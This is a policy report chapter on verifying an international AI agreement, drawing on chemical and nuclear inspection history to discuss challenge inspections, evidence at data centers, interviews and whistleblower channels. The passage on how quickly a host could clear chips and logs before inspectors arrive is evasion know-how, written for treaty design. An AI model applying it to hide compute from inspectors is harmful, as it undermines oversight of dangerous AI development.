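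Apollo's own terms support part of this criticism. Under these terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

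Even METR's broader access at Anthropic would not make its staff treaty inspectors.

| | Embedded evaluator | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | An agreement with the company | A treaty and the law that implements it |
| Main question | Is the model dangerous, and do the safeguards work? | Are the chips and training runs as declared? |
| Who chooses the people | The company chooses the organization | The inspectorate, under rules both parties accept |
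| Who receives the findings | The company and usually the public | The inspectorate and both governments |

The evaluators may learn things that inspectors who count chips would not, because METR could examine a training run from the inside, while a visitor to the same data center would see only running servers. But a company can end or narrow a voluntary program, and its government could order it to keep a secret project on systems that the evaluators can't see. China would also have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit chosen by an American company. To verify the reference agreement, the parties would have to give inspectors from both countries comparable access to training records, which neither company has offered.

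## Inspecting a suspected site at short notice

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Some arms control treaties also let a party request a challenge inspection of other sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for these inspections, but no member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

### From the request to the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member request an inspection of any place under another member's control. The request must include the name of the suspected state, a point of entry such as an airport, the size and type of the site, the rule the state may have broken, and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow. The requesting member sends the request to both the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons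 (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, and the 41 governments on its Executive Council.

The article encourages members to settle their doubts by asking questions first, and gives a questioned state up to ten days to answer. Members disagree about whether they must do this before requesting an inspection. Under the text, consultation is "without prejudice" to the right to request one. But China, Russia and Iran have argued that consultations must be completed first, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). An AI agreement with China would have to state explicitly whether consultation must come first, because ten days is long enough to empty a data center.

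The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Asada (2006), in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. The inspection therefore goes ahead if any 11 members do not vote to stop it.

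The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The host must be told the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, must let them in within 108 hours of landing, and can end the inspection after 84 hours. The table shows the slowest schedule these rules allow at an undeclared site if the host gets the minimum notice.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
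|---|---|
| 0 | The host learns the location |
| 12 | The inspectors land |
| 24 | The host must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the edge of the site and watch the exits themselves |
| 120 | The host must let them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay is time to negotiate the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. If the host rejects the requested perimeter, it can propose another, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site. The annex requires the host's perimeter to contain the whole area requested, which rules out the much narrower one that Greengarden expected Syria would have proposed. A dishonest host would gain more from a larger perimeter, which keeps inspectors farther from the buildings while they wait and adds places to hide things.

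Inside the perimeter, the host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The team can't include citizens of the accusing or accused state. The accusing state may send an observer, and if the host refuses the observer entry, the final report must record the refusal.

British officials practiced short-notice inspections at their own government sites. According to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, they concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

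Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report facts and describe how much access they had, but the treaty is vague about who then decides whether the host broke the rules. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that some negotiators wanted each member state to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. A Council decision needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, so 14 Council members can block a finding.

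### What a refusal means

A member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. If it refuses anyway, the Council can tell it to comply by a deadline, and the full membership can suspend some of its rights. Either can also take the case to the United Nations, but none of these bodies can force entry to the site.

Refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation, but innocent governments may also refuse because they have secrets to protect. Suppose that a government with a hidden data center would refuse eight times in ten and an innocent one twice in ten. If the suspicion had a 55 percent chance of being right, like the leads that survived every check in Norland, a refusal would raise that chance to 83 percent. It would raise a 10 percent chance only to 31 percent. An AI treaty should make refusal itself a breach, so that the other party can respond without claiming to know what is in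 the building.

A state that refuses an inspection may face few consequences, as North Korea's refusal in 1993 shows. The IAEA's standard agreement with its members allows a "special inspection" when the information a state provides is not enough. After the agency's board backed a visit to two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board then reported North Korea's breach to the UN Security Council, which in May called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty. China and Pakistan abstained.

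North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. In October of that year, an agreement froze the program but let North Korea postpone a full accounting until construction of two replacement reactors was well advanced. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

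The request did expose North Korea's unwillingness to be checked, and the freeze that followed lasted about eight years. Nuclear waste also remains useful evidence for a long time, so the agency could have learned a lot even from a late visit. An AI inspectorate that had to negotiate for months to get access would find much less.

### Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it

Other agreements make it easier or harder for a suspected state to avoid an inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its council to vote for an inspection, so 22 members can block one by abstaining or not attending.

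Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the agency's staff can request "complementary access" without a vote or an accusation. They can do so to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or to settle an inconsistency in its declarations. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they ask to see another building while already inspecting the same site. But outside the places that the state has declared, they may take only environmental samples, and a state that can't provide access may offer samples from nearby instead.

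Under Article X of the MIRI draft, as published by If Anyone Builds It, either a party's request or the inspectorate's own analysis can start the process of inspecting a suspected site. The executive council must then approve the inspection by a majority, based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities.

| | Who can start it | What stops it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | 31 of 41 votes against | Access within 108 hours of landing |
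| Test-ban treaty | Any member | Fewer than 30 of 51 votes in favor | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request |
| Additional Protocol | IAEA staff | No vote | 24 hours' notice, sometimes two |
| Article X | A party or the inspectorate | No majority in favor | Access within 24 hours of the decision |

The chemical treaty's rule is the hardest for a suspected state to defeat by lobbying. Article X is faster after the vote, but sets no deadline for the vote itself. It also requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. Under the draft, the inspectorate is expected to keep lists of approved inspectors, but these would help only if a party could not remove names after a request arrived.

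None of these voting rules works for a council of only the United States and China, since the accused would hold half the votes. The reference agreement could instead give each party a fixed number of inspections a year. The INF Treaty did this, initially allowing each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, but only at listed sites.

### Why nobody has requested one

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the chemical weapons treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it, but none of these accusations led to a request for an inspection. Tucker gives several possible reasons, including fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return and reluctance to reveal intelligence sources. Both reasons would apply strongly between the United States and China, which each have many sites they would not want the other to see.

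Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power protected the violator. Syria is the obvious example. The Washington policy institute FDD (2021) accuses Russia of using the OPCW to shield itself and the Syrian government from accountability for chemical attacks.

But Russia could not have stopped an inspection in the Council without persuading 30 other members to vote with it. A patron is more useful after the inspection, when 14 votes can block a finding and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. A government that expects to be blocked in this way may see little point in requesting an inspection. Patronage also doesn't explain why the United States had earlier held back with Iran, which had no comparable protector in the OPCW.

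A third possibility is that members had easier options. According to Trapp, the OPCW dealt with many shortcomings through informal clarification and technical help, partly to avoid the hostility an accusation would create. In 2014 it set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reported chemical attacks in Syria, so it did not have to wait for Syria to request an investigation of itself. The mission had no guaranteed timetable, and in April 2018 its inspectors were still waiting to reach the town of Douma more than a week after an attack there. A diplomatic source quoted in TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria* said that evidence might have disappeared in the meantime.

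The United States, Britain and France fired missiles in response to the Douma attack. One target was the Barzah research center near Damascus, which OPCW inspectors had already visited twice without finding a violation. Paul Walker, of the environmental group Green Cross International, asked why a government with enough intelligence to bomb such places had not requested an inspection of them. One possible answer is that inspectors can miss a violation. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first visit to Barzah, and the inspectors did not see every area. Laura Holgate, a former American official, told a reporter that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the organization.

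Finally, the procedure may have gone unused because it deterred cheating, which Asada considers its most important function. A government that knows inspectors can go anywhere may decide not to cheat. Nobody can count the violations it prevented, but it did not deter Syria. Deterrence also depends on the belief that someone will request an inspection, and each unanswered accusation weakens that belief. In a book reviewed by NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat criticize both the IAEA and the OPCW for not using special or challenge inspections. The reviewer replies that the organizations' members may not want them to go further.

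Retaliation and easier alternatives seem to explain more of the record than deterrence does, though no one can measure how much each contributes. This is a reason for the reference agreement to make short-notice visits routine. If each party were expected to use several every year, a request would be less insulting, and the other side would already be making requests of its own.

The inspectorate also needs enough people and money to respond. In Tucker's workshop scenario, an inspection required 30 people, but the two airlines serving the country could each carry only ten passengers a day. The OPCW in the scenario had to cut routine inspections to pay for the trip. In November 2026, the real OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).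 A party to an AI treaty could similarly weaken challenge inspections by withholding its contributions, without refusing an inspection. A separate fund for these inspections, paid in advance, would make this harder.

### What would be left at a data center

The chemical treaty's five days of warning may be acceptable for chemical weapons. Asada cites experts who think modern equipment can detect traces of a chemical agent in the vessels where it was made, even after thorough cleaning. Greengarden notes that investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after an attack, but that chlorine disperses quickly and leaves very little.

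A data center's building leaves lasting evidence, unlike the computing done inside it. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the operator starts clearing the site as soon as it gets notice.

| Evidence | How long it may last | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs | Minutes | The operator stops them remotely |
| Logs and saved models | Hours | Staff wipe the disks or take copies away |
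| Heat from cooling equipment | Hours | The equipment cools after the chips stop |
| Chips and servers | One or two days | Trucks remove them |
| Racks, cables and power lines inside | Days to weeks | Workers dismantle them |
| Cooling plant and substation | Weeks to months | Cranes remove them, in view of satellites |
| Suppliers' and utility records | Years | Someone alters them |

The 12,000 H100s suspected to be in Norland's chemical plant would fill 1,500 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms. If two people can remove a server in half an hour, 20 pairs working in shifts could clear the hall in about 38 hours. The servers would weigh 195 tonnes in total, or about ten large truckloads. Under the chemical treaty's slowest timetable, the last truck could leave ten hours before inspectors reached the gate.

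Norland would have to record its own traffic for part of that time. Asada calls such monitoring "utterly meaningless" if the host wants to hide a violation. Once inspectors arrive, they can check departing trucks, but the chemical treaty exempts people on foot and private cars. That exemption makes some sense for tonnes of chemicals but very little for a trained model on a pocket-sized drive. Article X would allow officials to inspect every person and vehicle leaving the site during the 24 hours before access, but someone could still send the model over the internet.

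Inspectors at an undeclared site don't need to find the model, since the cluster itself is a breach. Even a hall without chips would be hard to explain as part of a chemical plant if it had 12 megawatts of cooling, rows of racks and heavy power cables. If the treaty required parties to declare data centers when construction began, that hall would also be a breach.

A declared data center suspected of an undeclared training run is a harder case. Its chips and cooling are supposed to be there, so finding them proves nothing, and 24 hours' notice would probably give the operator time to stop the jobs and delete the logs. A better model is the two hours' notice that the IAEA can give when its inspectors are already on site, which is another reason to keep resident teams at the largest sites.

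At other sites, the inspectorate could collect what it can before giving notice. For example, it could order two thermal images a few hours apart. If a building that had been giving off 12 megawatts of heat went cold between them, the change would need explaining. The treaty's freeze on moving equipment could also cover deleting records, so that freshly wiped disks would count as a breach. Inspectors stationed in each country could reach the gate within hours, while the rest of the team was still traveling.

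### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start without an accusation. They propose a global network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with any information operators volunteered. An unusual pattern in this data would automatically trigger an inspection, even if no government was willing to accuse a state with a powerful ally. They don't specify how unusual the pattern would have to be.

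Such a trigger deals well with the fear of retaliation, because there would be no accuser to retaliate against. It also wouldn't require anyone to reveal an intelligence source. Under Article X, by contrast, the inspectorate's analysts can raise a case without a government's request, but a majority of governments must still approve a visit.

The trade-off is more false alarms. If the network checked 5,000 large sites every month and wrongly flagged one site in every 1,000 checks, it would produce 60 false alarms a year. Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, though the council can change this limit by majority vote. False alarms concentrated in one country could therefore use up all the inspections allowed there. A party might even cause a few deliberately, by running large cooling plants at innocent factories, to keep inspectors busy elsewhere.

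Less sensitive triggers would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. A government that knew the rule could also keep its hidden cluster just below the limit, or alter the electricity data before the network received it. Automatic triggers will therefore probably work better at declared sites, where inspectors can install their own meters, than in searches for hidden ones.

American warrant rules may also make declared sites easier to inspect than undeclared ones. A published rule for what triggers an inspection at every declared site could support a routine warrant, but an anomaly alone would rarely amount to probable cause at an undeclared site.

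The risk with requests by governments is that a party could use them to discover secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. The chemical treaty tries to prevent this by requiring evidence in advance and letting the Council consider afterwards whether the accuser should pay for an abusive inspection. The Council should base that judgment on what the accuser knew when it made the request. Inspectors following good leads, each with a 55 percent chance of being right, would still visit a site with no violation almost half the time, and governments would stop making honest requests if every such visit counted as abuse.

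The reference agreement could use both methods. The inspectorate would ask the operator about any anomaly at a declared site and, if it got no good answer within a day, send its staff to visit without a vote. For an undeclared site, a party would use one of its yearly inspections and submit its evidence to a small panel from other countries. The inspection would go ahead unless the panel voted to stop it by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

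## Interviewing scientists and keeping track of personnel

Engineers can remember a training run long after its logs are deleted, and interviews let inspectors learn what they remember, even when the engineers don't intend to reveal anything. Baker and colleagues expect that a large group of people would struggle to lie convincingly about the same project. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent, since IAEA inspectors may question a site's operators during complementary access, as Scher and colleagues note.

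### From the first question to the contradiction

Suppose the logs at Norland's declared data center show that 80,000 H100s spent 37 days answering customers' questions. That is long enough for a forbidden training run. Counting the chips could not reveal whether one took place, but interviewing an engineer might. When a chip breaks during a large training run, the whole job usually stops and engineers restart it from a saved copy, whereas chips serving customers carry on if one of them breaks. An engineer who remembers restarting the whole job after a chip broke is probably describing training.

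Inspectors first have to work out who would know. The table simplifies a longer list by Baker and colleagues.

| Suspected breach | People likely to know about it |
|---|---|
| A false description of declared work | The researchers and engineers who did it, and the officials who ordered the deception |
| An undeclared run at a declared site | The people running it, the cluster's managers, and engineers whose permitted work served as cover |
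| A hidden data center | All of these, plus builders, guards, suppliers and finance staff |

The host shouldn't choose who is interviewed, because it could send the people it had coached best. Inspectors could draw names at random from shift rosters and repair tickets, and include junior technicians and former employees. The host might still hide some employees or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing names with publications and social media, testing whether people know what their jobs require, and checking whether the number of staff is normal for the work.

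Inspectors should interview people from the same shift simultaneously and in separate rooms, so that nobody can pass on the questions. The most useful questions are about ordinary details that few people would think to rehearse, such as who was on call or which job had priority. Honest people forget things and disagree about dates, so one wrong date means little, but it is more suspicious if six engineers use the same unusual phrase.

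Inspectors then compare the answers with meter readings and repair records. They should hear a witness's account before showing any of this evidence, because a liar who has seen it can fit a story around it. Hartwig and colleagues (2006) trained Swedish police recruits to hold back evidence in this way. In about 85 percent of interviews, the trained recruits correctly judged whether a student playing a suspect was lying, compared with 56 percent for untrained recruits. Employees whom a government had coached for weeks would be harder to catch than these students.

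If the accounts and records disagree, inspectors go back to the witnesses and ask for an explanation. The engineer in Norland may have restarted the whole job as a safety drill, in which case colleagues should remember the drill too.

Interviews can also reveal an undeclared second team. Inspectors might ask who took over a departed colleague's work, where that colleague went, and who else uses the same software. An engineer could innocently mention fixing a fault for colleagues at a site that isn't in the register.

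### Minders and tape recorders in Iraq

When UNSCOM inspected Iraqi laboratories in the 1990s, security officials known as minders watched the Iraqi staff as well as the inspectors. A former inspector wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that mistakes could get the Iraqis killed. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present, inside or outside the country. But inspectors could not force anyone to talk, as ElBaradei pointed out in a discussion recorded by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

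By 28 January 2003, UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, had requested 16 private interviews and held none, according to the IAEA (2003). Some scientists came to the appointment but insisted on having a witness. Iraq reportedly discouraged private interviews until it relented in mid-February (Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*). Even then, a senior biologist kept his appointment but declined to be interviewed on UNMOVIC's terms (UN News' *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists*, 2003). By the time inspectors left on 18 March, UNMOVIC had held 14 of the 54 interviews it had requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

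Many scientists also wanted to tape their interviews, perhaps to prove to their own government that they had said nothing forbidden. UNMOVIC refused because it thought recorders, like minders, would inhibit witnesses (Reuters). Blix said that interviews with minders had some value, but that a long pattern of scientists refusing to be interviewed without them would be hard to interpret as anything but a sign of intimidation.

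The IAEA was more willing to compromise. It interviewed 17 people of its own choosing, and only two agreed to talk in private without a tape. It still found most of the interviews very helpful for understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities, according to its report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. An AI inspectorate should therefore accept a taped interview if it can't get a private one. The tape would make a confession unlikely, but the witness might still give technical details that contradict the records.

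Interviews with Iraqi scientists abroad never took place. UNMOVIC planned to invite scientists to Cyprus, but TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* notes that the resolution gave no instructions for getting them and their families out. Gulf News reported that ElBaradei wanted assurances from Washington that they could get asylum or return home safely. The IAEA settled the terms for interviews abroad only shortly before the inspections stopped.

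### Why truthful denials were disbelieved

In June 2003, Blix said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programs. The Iraqis who had denied having such programs seem mostly to have told the truth. Few people believed them, because their government had lied before.

In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. After inspectors found evidence of much more, it admitted in 1996 to producing 3.9 tonnes (UNMOVIC, *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, 2005). It had also left two-thirds of its operational missiles and all its biological weapons out of its declarations, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed banned weapons in 1991, but it could not prove how many because the destruction was unsupervised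 and the records were incomplete.

Testimony from people who had destroyed anthrax in Iraq was one of the few remaining kinds of evidence. Iraq eventually named some of them, but the inspectors left before interviewing them. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that the early falsehoods had made it almost impossible for Iraq to remove doubts later. South Africa and Libya admitted their past programs and invited inspectors in, and their declarations were much easier to accept.

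A denial is evidence only if someone with something to hide would be less likely to give it than someone with nothing to hide. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden program, and that each witness who knew of it would have a 10 percent chance of letting something slip in a private interview. Fourteen denials would reduce their suspicion to 19 percent, and 54 would reduce it to less than 1 percent. If a minder's presence made a slip almost impossible, even 54 denials would barely reduce their suspicion. The calculation assumes that every witness would have known about the program and that their slips are independent, so real denials would be less reassuring.

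A party to an AI treaty could get into the same position by lying about a few thousand chips in its first inventory. Its engineers might then find that nobody believes their honest answers about much larger clusters. This is another reason to let parties correct their first inventories without penalty.

### Iran's refusals and the killing of scientists

Governments may also refuse interviews to protect their scientists. Western officials regarded Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist at Iran's defense ministry, as the leader of the country's past nuclear weapons work. In March 2007 the UN Security Council sanctioned him and noted that Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview him. Assassins killed him in November 2020.

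Attackers had already killed four other Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers between 2010 and 2012. In May 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said he would not allow foreigners to interview the country's nuclear scientists. Israel killed at least 14 more when it attacked Iran in June 2025, according to its ambassador to France. One of the dead, Fereydoon Abbasi, had been on the same 2007 sanctions list and had survived a bomb attack in 2010.

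Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names. No public evidence shows that inspectors' records led to any of the killings, and the sanctions list was public. Iran refused the interview with Fakhrizadeh years before the killings of 2010 to 2012, so they can't explain its original refusal. But they give any government a plausible reason to refuse interviews in future.

AI companies publish many of their researchers' names, so withholding those names from inspectors would protect few people. Staff at military laboratories are at greater risk. A host could give the inspectorate a list of their roles and code numbers and keep the names itself. Inspectors would choose numbers at random and meet those people in person, without taking a list of names home.

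### Proposals for interviewing AI engineers

Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places, guaranteeing participants' safety, and limiting questions to compliance with the agreement. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. That seems right for the practical arrangements, which need no new technology, but UNMOVIC held only 14 private interviews even though it had the backing of a Security Council resolution.

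A neutral interview site can be in the witness's own country. Baker and colleagues suggest a building near the employer's offices that the verifier secures. Witnesses' safety is harder to guarantee, because they go home afterwards to a country that the inspectorate doesn't control. Inspectors could ask to meet the same people again six months later, so that the inspectorate would at least know if some of them had vanished or lost their jobs. The treaty could also make retaliation a breach.

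Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the researcher's home state could oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. This would protect researchers from foreign officials who threatened or tried to recruit them, but it would also put a minder back in the room. A better compromise might be to let the home state watch through a window without hearing the answers.

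Limiting the questions protects trade secrets. Inspectors could ask which jobs ran on a cluster in March and how many chips they used, but not how the developer improved its training method. Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree on the permitted questions, so that a company can learn from its employees whether inspectors asked anything else. The parties should agree on topics but leave the exact wording open, since a company could rehearse answers to a fixed list.

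Baker and colleagues also describe a way for employees to check a declaration that inspectors aren't allowed to read. The company loads the declaration onto a computer in a guarded room. An engineer reads the parts about his or her own work, while a representative from each side watches without being able to see the screen. The engineer then tells the inspectors whether the declaration is accurate. The company keeps its secrets and can't easily tell which entries the engineer checked. The method fails if everyone with the relevant knowledge is willing to lie.

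Interviews take a manageable amount of time. Three private interviews in Iraq each lasted two and a half to four hours, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*. Ten pairs of inspectors, each holding two interviews a day, would need 15 working days to question all 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4.

### Lie detection

A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, but none exists. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from experiments with more than 24,000 participants in total and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Software does somewhat better under easy conditions. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on written statements about people's weekend plans, and it correctly classified about two-thirds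 of the statements as true or false.

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that tests about a specific event perform well above chance but far from perfectly on people who aren't trained to beat them. It found less support for using them to screen employees. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and a test strict enough to catch eight of them also flags about 1,600 innocent people.

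Suppose inspectors give a test with the same error rates to 500 engineers in Norland, ten of whom know about a hidden cluster. About eight of the ten and 78 of the others would fail, a total of 86. If there were no hidden cluster, about 80 would fail. A difference of six could easily arise by chance, so the test would barely help inspectors tell whether Norland had a hidden cluster. A government could also train its engineers to beat the polygraph.

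Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection could make interviews more reliable, but they recommend against developing it because it could be abused. A government could use it to question dissidents, or to ask every AI engineer whether they had spoken to inspectors. That would threaten the voluntary reports that verifiers also depend on. In the United States, a 1988 law bars most private employers from asking their staff to take lie detector tests, so Congress would have to make an exception for treaty interviews.

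### Registers of researchers

Inspectors can't ask to see a missing engineer if they don't know the engineer exists. In 2003 Iraq gave the IAEA an updated list of 430 key technical staff from its past nuclear program, with their current workplaces. The agency thought the list covered the great majority of the essential people.

The MIRI draft calls for monitoring the employment of researchers who have worked on restricted AI topics or now work in related fields. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. It was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and it relied more on funding civilian research than on surveillance.

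How many people a register would cover depends on where it draws the line.

| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI development | Probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About a million |

Some specialties have few enough experts to track closely. A government that wanted to defeat monitoring devices inside chips would probably need hardware security experts. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues thought there were only 100 to 200 researchers in that field in the United States, including graduate students.

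A register could require notice within 30 days when someone on it changes jobs. It would then show if several specialists had moved to the same ministry, even if none had a public profile. Inspectors could also ask to meet a sample of people at their stated workplaces to check whether they really work there.

A small secret team could escape these checks. Suppose Norland has 5,000 people on its register and moves 20 of them to a hidden project without changing their official employer. No job notices would appear. If inspectors interviewed 300 people at random, they would have a 71 percent chance of interviewing at least one member of the team. But if each member they interviewed had only a 10 percent chance of revealing anything, the chance of learning about the project would be about 11 percent. For a team of five, it would be about 3 percent. Norland could also recruit new graduates or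 military engineers who had never been on the register. Scher and colleagues concede that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

Under the reference agreement, even a small research team would need thousands of chips, and therefore technicians and suppliers. Most of them would not be on a register of researchers. Adding them to it would improve coverage but put hundreds of thousands of people under observation, nearly all of whom had done nothing suspicious.

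A government could use even a small register to stop researchers from traveling or to punish them for dissent. A foreign intelligence service that stole the register would have a list of people to recruit or kill. Some scientists might avoid useful subjects to stay off it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse researcher tracking, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They accept the risk because their draft also bans some research.

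The reference agreement bans no research, so the case for tracking researchers in general is much weaker. The agreement could instead list only the people responsible for declared clusters and large training runs, identify them by role and code number, and delete each entry two years after the person leaves the job. Inspectors would then know whom to ask about declared work. To find a hidden team, they would need other evidence, including reports from people who come forward.

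## Giving laboratory employees a way to report violations

Inspectors can interview engineers and hope that one lets something slip, but a whistleblower chooses to speak and may reveal something inspectors would never have thought to ask about, such as the address of a hidden data center. Researchers have proposed building such reports into arms control since the 1950s, but no major arms treaty has come to rely on them.

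### Inspection by the people

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study, examined how to verify a ban on producing major weapons. Melman concluded that inspecting only factories and materials would leave gaps. But he estimated that making 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 worker-years, and one defector among so many people could reveal the project. He therefore proposed "inspection by the people", in which the treaty would require citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate.

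The inspectorate would get broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain the agreement and describe the signs of a violation. Citizens would report by post. To check that their letters arrived, the inspectorate would constantly mail itself test letters from all over the country. If a government stopped one letter in ten, 30 test letters would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. Test letters would be less useful against a government that read the mail, delivered all of it and then arrested the senders. Melman suggested special inks, papers and adhesives to reveal tampering.

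His study included opinion surveys in six countries. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed.

| Country | Reporting should be everyone's duty | I would report a secret weapons effort |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73 | 80 |
| Britain | 54 | 50 |
| France | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 86 | 73 |
| India | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 80 | 83 |

Melman did not expect everyone who said yes to follow through, but thought that even half of them would be a powerful obstacle to cheating. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, pointed out a more serious flaw in the surveys. They asked what people would do if "someone" in their country were secretly making forbidden weapons. Many people who would report a criminal gang might not report their own government, and governments are the most worrying potential violators of an AI treaty.

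Other writers soon added details. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter that offered informants rewards and asylum. Lewis Bohn, who had suggested a similar scheme in a 1956 RAND memorandum, wanted every party to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectorate. When a scientist asked Khrushchev in 1960 whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time, but nobody found out whether he meant it.

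The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project during World War II, revived the idea after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that inspections and instruments could not give enough certainty for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, since even a few hidden bombs would be dangerous. He therefore wanted citizens to have a legal right and duty to report violations, and scientists' organizations to watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing. In the 1958 surveys, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of other people.

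### Vanunu, and why no treaty used the idea

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. After leaving his job, he gave about 60 photographs of the site to the Sunday Times in London, which published his account in October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel had perhaps 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, many more than outsiders had thought. Israeli agents had meanwhile lured him to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel barred him from leaving the country after his release in 2004.

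Vanunu, a technician with a camera, revealed what decades of outside monitoring had not, but only after he had left both the job and the country. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, and no international body had a duty to hear or protect him. Rotblat cited him as an example of how states punish people who put humanity above national law. Rotblat proposed changing the law, which takes years, and teaching people "loyalty to mankind", which probably takes much longer.

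Portnoy's proposal came closest to a plan for a trial of such reporting. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles, and satellites could not show whether a missile carried one warhead or several. Portnoy suggested banning missiles with several warheads and inviting citizens of both countries to report violations by mail. The 1972 agreements did not limit the number of warheads and relied on satellites for verification.

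Portnoy thought the most persistent objection was political, because no major power wanted its citizens to decide for themselves when to be disloyal. Reporting by citizens had also been part of plans for general disarmament, which governments stopped taking seriously in the 1960s. Melman doubted that people in the Soviet Union would feel free to report, so the United States would probably have exposed more of its own violations than it learned of Soviet ones. Some writers cited by Portnoy expected the opposite, because people living under a repressive government have more reason to turn against it. The Soviet biological weapons program is evidence against their view, since it stayed largely secret for about 14 years.

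The reference agreement would face the same imbalance if American engineers felt freer to report violations than Chinese engineers did. Employee reporting should therefore supplement the other ways of checking compliance, and neither party should have to depend on it.

### A channel for AI staff

Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower program for people who work on AI could operate, while Article X of the MIRI draft, as published by If Anyone Builds It, focuses on their legal rights.

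| Question | Baker and colleagues | Article X |
|---|---|---|
| What can people report? | Forbidden AI work, false declarations and attempts to defeat other checks | Actual, attempted or planned violations, and anything else that poses a serious risk of human extinction |
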